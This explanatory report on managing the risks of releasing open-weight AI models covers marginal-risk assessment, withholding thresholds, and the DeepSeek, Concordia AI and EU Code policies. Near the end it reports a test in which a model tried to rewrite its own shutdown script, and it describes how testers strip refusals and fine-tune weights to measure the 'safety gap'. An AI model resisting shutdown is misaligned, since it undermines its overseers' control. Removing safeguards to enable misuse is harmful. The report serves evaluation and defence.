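1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor specifies who would do what, and with which resources. Individual hackers, small groups and states might search for flaws. Individuals and online groups make fake images of people they know and of public figures.
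2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. People had long made fake images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using simpler techniques.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software companies scan their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws. Social media platforms can remove images, and a charity coordinates removal across several platforms.
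4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They found clear evidence of harm from open image generators, which people can fine-tune to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the altered model, non-experts can use it.
5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Language models can also help defenders find flaws. Image generators are harder to contain because many run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against models made specifically for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.
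6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment of flaw-finding assumes that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers and will use them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between the two.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake images. They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One was Seger and colleagues' paper, whose discussion of cyberattacks neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open models have increased the danger.

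Their conclusion about hacking is now out of date. It depended on the balance between attack and defence not changing much as models improved. AISI recorded a jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026, which makes that assumption doubtful. An assessor would have to repeat at least the last three steps with current models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

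The six steps also can't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet, which matter more when a release is irreversible.

### How the baseline decides the answer

"Risk without the release" can mean several things, and the meaning chosen often determines the result. Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a hospital's computers and would have an 8% chance of succeeding within a year if a developer published a new model's weights. The numbers in this table are invented.

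| Situation without the release | Group's chance of success | Marginal risk of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models exist | 2% | 6 percentage points |
| People can download only the existing open models | 5% | 3 percentage points |
| The developer offers the new model only as a hosted service | 6% | 2 percentage points |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much AI as a whole has raised the danger, the second how much this model adds to the danger from what people can already download, and the third how much the developer would add by publishing the weights instead of hosting the model. A developer choosing between publishing and hosting needs the third result. The developer also has to test the hosted model's safeguards, because if they are easy to get around, hosting may be nearly as dangerous as publishing. Kapoor and colleagues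 warn against assuming that a closed release is safer.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how much the choice of baseline can matter. A downloadable model that approaches experts' scores on laboratory questions could be a large step compared with a world without AI. But people could already download DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which had similar scores, so gpt-oss-120b added little on that test.

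The baseline can also change with time. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, publishing now adds risk only for those three months. Developers have an incentive to predict that a rival will do so, so a standard would need to specify what evidence they must give.

### How small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. Suppose a standard allows each new release to add up to 10% to the risk left by the one before. After eight releases, the risk would be

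1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.14

times its original level. Every release would have complied with the standard, and the risk would have more than doubled.

This could happen quickly. Between June and early December 2026, developers published the weights of at least five strong models: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. At that rate, eight releases would take about ten months. Not all of them would use the full allowance, since a model weaker than an existing open one may add almost nothing.

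The calculation also assumes that the increases compound and that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defences removed 5% of the risk after each release, the total after eight releases would be about 1.42 times the original. If they removed 10%, it would fall slightly below the original. The outcome therefore depends as much on the pace of defensive work as on the limit for each release.

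A standard could prevent the drift by measuring every release against the same fixed starting point and capping the total at 10%. But once earlier models had reached that cap, the standard would block a later model even if it added almost nothing to what people could already download. Tse and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which developers assess each release but periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The same difficulty affects any rule that compares a new model with an existing reference model.

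### The US government's answer in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The report adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

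The NTIA report assessed the models of 2024, and its advice was consistent with what Kapoor and colleagues had found a few months earlier. It can't settle whether to restrict models released in 2026, because it made restrictions depend on evidence the government had yet to collect. Evidence from monitoring also comes too late for models already published, so it can inform only decisions about later ones.

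### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, revived the question in Washington in July 2026. Reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using such models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

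The open letter followed two days later. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. The letter argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and save customers from depending on one supplier. It asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

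On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and open-source organisations that develops shared security tools. In its launch statement, the alliance asked governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few providers. But it acknowledged that people could remove safeguards or use open models in cyberattacks, and called for rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use.

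Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei responded the same day, saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the attackers. He mainly feared that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, which he considered a danger whether or not they published the weights. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

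Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected two claims he found in it: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The letter's wording on safety is more cautious. It says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

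Both sides had money at stake. Axios observed that Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to closed models, while Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, adds that Nvidia does not want a few large customers to dominate AI, because they could design their own chips and cut into its profits. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims against outside evidence, but they don't show which claims are wrong. Nor do they fully predict who took which side, since OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell closed models.

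The two sides were closer on policy than the argument suggested. Neither wanted a ban, and both supported evaluating models. But Amodei wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas the letter called for protections to follow demonstrated harm. That position is hard to reconcile with its statement that developers lose control of published weights, because the protections would come too late for the model that caused the harm. Testing before release avoids this problem, but expensive tests could keep out small competitors. This is a reason to exempt less capable models, as the industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would do.

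American companies continued to publish open models after the dispute. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that the company called the most capable American open-weight model to date, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). Amodei's proposal would have required testing such a model if it was capable enough, but he did not specify which results should stop a developer from publishing the weights.

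## Where to draw the line for withholding a model

A duty to test models has little effect unless someone decides which results should stop a release. A sharing standard would set withholding thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it forbids or delays a given kind of release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would do the same. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe three common types of threshold, based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and the risk it poses. The EU and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also use a fourth type, which compares the model with an existing one.

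| Threshold | What it measures | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations performed in training | Before training begins | Says little about what the model can do |
| Measured capability | Results of tests and trials | After training | Tests can miss abilities, and scores may not track harm |
| Reference model | The gap between the model's results and another model's | After training, until the reference changes | Moves whenever someone releases a better model |
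| Estimated risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | After a long analysis | Estimates are often too uncertain to give a clear answer |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup>. A common estimate of the total is

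operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses in any one computation and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, *N* is about 104 billion. If Moonshot had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the total would be about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the European line and below the American one.

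A developer can calculate a model's training compute before spending any money on training, and the result does not depend on how well anyone tests the model. But training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Distillation also transfers some of a large model's ability to a small one that stays far below the compute threshold. Raman and colleagues add that there is no standard way to measure compute, and that a model can pose intolerable risks without a large training run. They describe compute as an initial filter for finding models that need closer examination. Compute is much more useful for that than for deciding whether to withhold a model's weights.

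### Measured capability

A capability threshold is an ability a model must not have or a test result it must not reach. Most leading companies use them in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Capability thresholds are popular partly because developers can use them without estimating how many people would attempt an attack.

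A company that draws its line at the level of a human expert still treats help just short of that level as tolerable, whether or not it has estimated how many attacks might follow. Raman and colleagues say such thresholds contain an implicit tolerance for risk. The tests can also understate a model's ability if the testers use poor prompts or give up too early.

Raman and colleagues want a lower threshold for open-weight models than the one companies use for hosted models. Anthropic had defined its red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by reference to human experts. Raman and colleagues suggest keeping models intended for open release well below that level, for example by setting the threshold halfway to it. They would also set some thresholds without counting guardrails, because these are so easy to bypass or remove.

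A threshold set "halfway" to expert performance depends on whether the starting point is the novices' score or zero. If novices score 40 on a test and experts score 90, the threshold is 65 when starting from the novices' score and 45 when starting from zero. A model that scores 50 would exceed only the lower threshold.

### Comparison with a reference model

A reference threshold turns the idea of marginal risk into a rule. The developer runs the same tests on its own model and an existing one, and may publish its own if it scores no higher. This is the easiest capability rule to agree on because nobody has to decide what score is dangerous.

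It is also the easiest to erode, since small permitted increases can add up from one release to the next. Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with tools such as internet search as part of an assessment, but they reject making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with earlier ones. They call that "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Open weights cannot be recalled, so a baseline built from them can only rise as more models are released.

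### Estimated risk

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually as a combination of likelihood and severity. Other industries have long worked this way. The US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed. If a device fails once in 1,000 uses, one failure in 50 causes an injury, and 10,000 patients each use it once, the expected number of injuries is

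0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 0.2

Manufacturers get those rates from trials and past failures, but there is no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic. If assessors estimated the yearly chance at between one in 100,000 and one in 100, they could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of one in 10,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which it attributes to the speed of technological change.

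Some companies nevertheless aim for numerical thresholds. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, describes some that it "may utilize" to manage risk, which is a weak commitment. Raman and colleagues recommend using several kinds of threshold together and aiming for "good, not perfect" ones that err on the side of safety. The Chinese drafts of 2026 follow the first recommendation by combining comparisons, capability tests and judgements of risk.

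### Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk. They found that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights. They start with a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which marks an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safety measures. The detailed definitions come from a companion document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2026. It covers hacking, biological weapons, chemical hazards, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI.

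To judge how close a release comes to a red line, assessors consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model and under what rules and oversight. A hosted model runs where its provider allows, while anyone can put downloaded weights into a hospital system or run them on a private server.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Open release reaches all of them at once.
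- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible once its safeguards are gone. Assessors should look especially for "bottleneck" abilities, whose absence would prevent an attack from working.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

The environment, the threat sources and the capability together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. Tse and colleagues want assessors to judge the dimensions together, but they give no formula or scale for any of them.

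Their case for lower open-weight thresholds rests on what a hosting company's safeguards do. Suppose that attackers who get a model's full help succeed 10% of the time, and that the provider's safeguards stop four in five attackers from getting that help. Ignoring attackers who succeed without the model, the success rate with the hosted version is

10% × 0.2 = 2%

If a standard allows a success rate of at most 2%, the provider may host this model but not publish its weights. A publishable model would have to be weak enough that its full help led to success at most 2% of the time. The same limit on harm therefore permits less capability in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

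The numbers in this example are invented, and the size of the difference depends on the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped only one attacker in ten, the hosted model would have a success rate of 9%, and there would be little reason to treat the two channels differently. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models, and that their argument assumes good governance by the provider. They also think open-weight thresholds could rise if the wider community becomes good at finding threats and building defences.

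The assessment places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, including from copies that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or hosting the model while it evaluates open release |
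| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

The yellow zone is the most useful part of the scheme because it gives developers alternatives to publishing or refusing. However, one of these is a gated download, which a leak could make open. If assessors move a model to the red zone after its release, the developer can no longer suspend anything, and Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures by the rest of society.

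Relying on overall judgement makes the framework adaptable but hard to apply consistently. Raman and colleagues argue that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, but two competent teams could easily disagree about a country's resilience. It is also unclear which country to consider, since people everywhere can download the weights at once. A release that a country with strong cybersecurity could absorb might do serious damage in one without it.

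### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on copies that readers had saved. The removal makes the policy's status uncertain, but it does not show that DeepSeek abandoned the policy.

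DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and set out when it would make an exception. It assesses hosted services and open-weight releases separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for one does not carry over to the other. The assessment covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

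DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets: the strongest models that anyone can download, and the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. It uses the comparison to rate the model separately in each risk area, regardless of the model's overall ranking, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. A model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at biology would therefore get a high rating for biology.

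| Rating | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier set | Red-line analysis and three further conditions |
| L3 | At or above the frontier set | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the three conditions for L2:

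1. DeepSeek strictly applies its safety measures and gives priority to those that still work after release.
2. It tests the model without the service's guardrails and considers a staged release.
3. Its AI ethics committee explicitly approves the release.

At L3, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee must also approve these releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

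DeepSeek and Z.ai both base their red lines on the *Framework 2.0*. But DeepSeek's analysis defines them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, and 观察者网's account does not mention societal resilience. Leaving resilience out would avoid having to choose which society to consider, but would also ignore improvements in defence.

DeepSeek's policy is stricter than a simple comparison because an L2 or L3 model must also be acceptable in absolute terms. But it is less restrictive than some headlines suggested, because DeepSeek could publish a model that matches the best closed models in hacking if it found a sufficient margin, and the second L2 condition only requires the company to consider a staged release.

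The largest gap is at L1, where DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis. If the strongest open model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model could still go through the ordinary procedure. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk might stop it, but the analysis most likely to detect the problem would not have been done.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

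The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also uses reference models, though for a different purpose. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter lets signatories do less work on a model if, for a particular systemic risk, it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. For example, they need not commission independent evaluators for that risk.

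A developer can use this provision only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Finally, it must have no known difference from the reference model, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must also have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or have gone through the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, which is easy with its own earlier models and much harder with a competitor's. Exempting older models from the risk process is a weakness, but the general principle is better than DeepSeek's, since being the strongest open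 model does not by itself make a model a suitable reference.

The provision shortens the assessment but does not authorize anyone to publish weights. A developer could not justify publishing a model just by pointing to a hosted one with higher scores, because moving from a supervised service to an open download removes safeguards.

Elsewhere the Code uses a looser comparison. METR's (2025) example of a company framework based on the Code includes measures to protect unreleased weights from theft, such as encryption and limits on staff access. The developer can skip these measures if at least one open-weight model on the market is more capable than its own. A thief would gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the open-weight model does not have to be safe, so any developer can relax the duty for others by releasing the weights of a more capable model.

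### Limits based on text prediction

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes from the average loss over *n* tokens:

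loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

The proposal was about which models companies should build, and it appeared during a wider debate about slowing down. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that on the same day Amodei suggested considering a speed limit on AI systems improving their own successors. Perplexity also has some appeal for a sharing standard, because it is a single number that a developer can calculate without designing a test for every danger, and anyone with the weights can check it.

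Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), but also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

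These objections apply even more strongly to using perplexity as a withholding threshold. Two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they know about viruses, especially if one developer removed that material from the training data. A rule based on perplexity would treat both models alike and give developers no reason to remove such material.

### One model, two dates

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that scores 70 on a test of hacking ability. The best open model scores 60 and the best closed model 80. Novices score 40 and experts 90. Training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the model gets an L1 rating in DeepSeek's other three risk areas. Before the developer decides, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75.

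Suppose the chance of a serious attack within a year is 3% with the existing open models and would be 5% if the developer published its own. Once the rival's model is out, the chance is 6% whether or not the developer publishes. All these figures are invented.

| Scheme | Before the rival's release | After the rival's release | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Examine the model further | Examine the model further | No |
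| Raman and colleagues' halfway line, here 65 | Withhold | Withhold | No |
| DeepSeek's rating | L2: red-line analysis and committee approval | L1: ordinary evaluation | Yes |
| "Similarly safe or safer" than the best open model | No | Only if the rival's model qualifies as a reference and the other conditions hold | Possibly |
| Code's duty to protect unreleased weights | Applies | Does not apply, if the rival's model is also better overall | Probably |
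| Tse and colleagues' zones | Probably yellow | Yellow or green | Possibly |
| Total risk of at most 4% | 5%: withhold | 6%: withhold | No |
| Added risk of at most 1 percentage point | 2 points: withhold | 0 points: publish | Yes |

Several verdicts become more permissive even though the developer has not altered its model. Only the verdicts from rules that compare the model with what else is available have changed. A limit on perplexity would produce the same verdict on both dates.

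Tse and colleagues' framework contains both kinds of rule, so its result is unclear. Its red lines are fixed outcomes, so the rival's release does not move them. But Tse and colleagues also say that a model adds minimal risk if it replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. They do not say which rule should prevail when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds minimal risk.

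A decision to withhold a model should arguably change once a rival releases a better hacking model, because attackers can already download the stronger one and withholding the weaker one achieves little. A fixed limit on total risk doesn't account for this, and gives the developer even more reason to withhold its model after the rival's release.

The argument against this is that the rival may have published its model without any assessment. If that model becomes the reference for everyone else, the least careful developer sets the standard. A company that finds the L2 procedure inconvenient can also wait for someone else to publish. The upper boundary moves in the same way, so if a closed developer released a model that scored 90, a model scoring 80 would drop from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented margin.

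Scores are also less exact than the boundaries suggest. Suppose the 70 and the 75 each have a standard error of 3 points, meaning that repeated testing would typically give results about 3 points apart from the true value. The standard error of the difference is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

so a 95% confidence interval for the rival's lead runs from about −3 to +13 points. The developer's model could be the better hacker, yet DeepSeek's scheme would rate it L1 if the company compared only the average scores.

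A standard could reduce these problems by adopting the Code's idea that a reference model must itself be acceptable. The rival's unassessed model would then stay out of the reference set, and the developer's model would remain at L2. This would preserve the incentive to assess models properly, but it could keep a compliant developer waiting while its rival gains users.

A better compromise would require a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed score, such as 65 in this example, and use the reference comparison only to decide what else the developer must do. The model that scores 70 would then get the analysis on both dates. After the rival's release, the developer might be able to skip a staged rollout, but would still have to assess whether the model was too dangerous to publish at all.

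### Putting a number on the margin

DeepSeek makes the safety margin decisive at L3 but has not said how large it must be. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analyses. 程 lists five things it records when estimating a risk: severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, the release's marginal contribution, and its contribution to cumulative risk. These are sensible inputs for a margin, but 程 considers quantifying one an open problem for the whole industry.

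Researchers can measure a model's uplift, or how much it improves people's performance, by comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to apply a threshold to the result. The developer can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose 30% of the people with the model complete a dangerous task, against 20% of those without it, and the limit is an uplift of 15 percentage points. The average uplift is 10 points, so the model passes on that basis however few people took part. The upper end of the interval depends on the size of the study:

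| People in each group | 95% confidence interval for the uplift | Is the upper end below 15 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 to 22 points | No |
| 400 | 4 to 16 points | No |
| 600 | 5 to just under 15 points | Yes |

Using the upper end of the interval puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can reduce it by running a larger study. This is the better rule for a decision nobody can reverse. But a study with 1,200 participants would be expensive for a small company, so a standard might allow companies to share studies or let a public institute run them. Raman and colleagues suggest more testing when the interval overlaps the threshold, which would avoid treating an inconclusive result as proof of danger.

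Sampling error is only one source of uncertainty. Others may fine-tune the weights or connect them to better tools after release, and the testers may have missed something. The Code asks signatories to allow for such changes when they set a safety margin, and METR (2025) includes safety margins among the features of evaluation in a later version of its example framework. A standard could give each source an explicit allowance:

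margin = red line − (measured score + testing error + gains from fine-tuning + gains from later tools)

Take the model that scores 70 and suppose that the red line for hacking is 90. With allowances of 6 points for testing error, 8 for fine-tuning and 5 for later tools, the margin is

90 − (70 + 6 + 8 + 5) = 1 point

A developer that ignored everything except the measured score would report a margin of 20. Adding the allowances together is cautious, since the worst case may not occur for all of them at once. But it also assumes their effects don't reinforce one another. If they do, even this margin could be too small. Publishing the calculation would at least let outsiders see which allowance they disagree with.

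Test points are a poor unit for the margin if they don't correspond to steps towards harm. A model might gain 10 points by solving more easy puzzles, or 2 by learning the one step it still needed to complete an attack. The bottleneck abilities in Tse and colleagues' framework suggest a better unit, which is the number of necessary steps in an attack that the model still cannot perform or help a novice perform. Raman and colleagues' halfway line is cruder but easier to apply, and it could be used in a standard while researchers work on better measures.

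### Who sets the red line

Setting a red line requires choosing how much harm is tolerable and working out which test results indicate that a model could cause that much. A government might decide, for example, that no single release should raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 100,000. Engineers cannot derive this limit from test data, because it depends on how people value safety against the benefits of open models. Translating the limit into a test score is a technical task that a standards committee could do, though the result may be uncertain.

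At present, developers mostly make both decisions themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the Code with company policies, the Code requires signatories to set and justify "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. DeepSeek took its red lines from outside the company, but its own ethics committee decides whether a model is far enough from them. The committee has at least seven members from departments including management, safety, legal affairs and product development, and can invite outside experts, according to 刘. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. This protects the evaluators from some pressure, but the final decision still rests with employees of a company that benefits from publishing its models.

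Concordia AI has an unusually large role in the Chinese system. It helped write the *Framework 2.0*, adapted it for open weights with Z.ai, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's request. Companies' decisions are easier to compare when they rely on the same source, but an error in Concordia's understanding of risk could affect both the rules and the checks on them.

Raman and colleagues propose a clearer division of labour. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe different harms are, governments would set the levels that society accepts, and developers would keep their models below those levels. They also want people from outside AI to take part, such as specialists in national security and human rights. Their report recommends how to set thresholds, but they deliberately do not draw red lines for intolerable outcomes.

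National governments could still set different thresholds. Tse and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel that said in July 2026 that shared and standardised risk thresholds were urgently needed. If one country tolerated ten times as much risk as another, its developers could publish models that the other country had told its own developers to withhold, and people in both countries could download them.

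## Testing a model as others could alter it

Every threshold in a sharing standard depends on test results, so the standard also has to specify which version of a model the developer must test. A test of the version the developer plans to publish shows how the model behaves for people who use it unchanged, but it understates what the release makes possible, because some people will alter the model and others will download the altered copies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed disclosures by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of them had tested an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

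### Four versions of one model

Testers could examine at least four versions of the same model:

| Version | Safeguards still working | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider's filters and monitoring, and refusal training | Customers |
| Weights as released | Refusal training | People who download the model and change nothing |
| Weights with the refusals removed | Any gaps the developer left in the model's knowledge | People who download an "uncensored" copy |
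| Weights trained further for a dangerous task | The same gaps, if they survive the training | A skilled attacker, and anyone who gets a copy from that attacker |

Worst-case evaluation means testing the most dangerous version of a model that a given attacker could plausibly make from its weights. Testers remove the model's refusals, often train it further, and give it the tools an attacker would use. Tse and colleagues consider these tests necessary before an open-weight release and say testers need full access to the weights to run them.

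Testers can report only the worst version they managed to make, and an attacker with more time or better data may make a more dangerous one. The result is therefore a lower bound on the danger, although Tse and colleagues describe it as a tighter upper bound.

### With and without the provider's filters

A provider's filters alone can greatly change a test result. In one test from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

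People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so 40% is the relevant rate for an open-weight release. Testing only the hosted service would have produced a rate less than a third as high.

In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they knew of no substantial evidence that it does. This result is some evidence, since the behaviour became more than three times as common without filters, but a staged shutdown test is a poor guide to how often the model would cause trouble in ordinary use.

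刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 requires any model meant for open release to be tested without the service's guardrails, whatever its rating from L1 to L3. This requirement covers the weights as released, but a worst-case evaluation would also remove the model's refusals.

### The gap grows with the model

Dombrowski and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote software that compares a model with and without its safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap. To estimate the capability of each version, they multiplied two numbers:

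effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model helps with.

The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed this accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. Meta's refusal training had made the models refuse most dangerous requests without reducing their knowledge.

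The next table shows why size matters. It uses the two accuracy figures for Llama and assumes, for simplicity, that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both models.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028 | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.043 |
| Without safeguards | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.523 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

With safeguards, the two models look about equally safe. The actual measurements showed the same pattern. Most of the original Llama models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, while the altered ones became more dangerous as they grew. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the others even when unaltered. A standard that tested only released versions would miss most of the danger that comes with scale.

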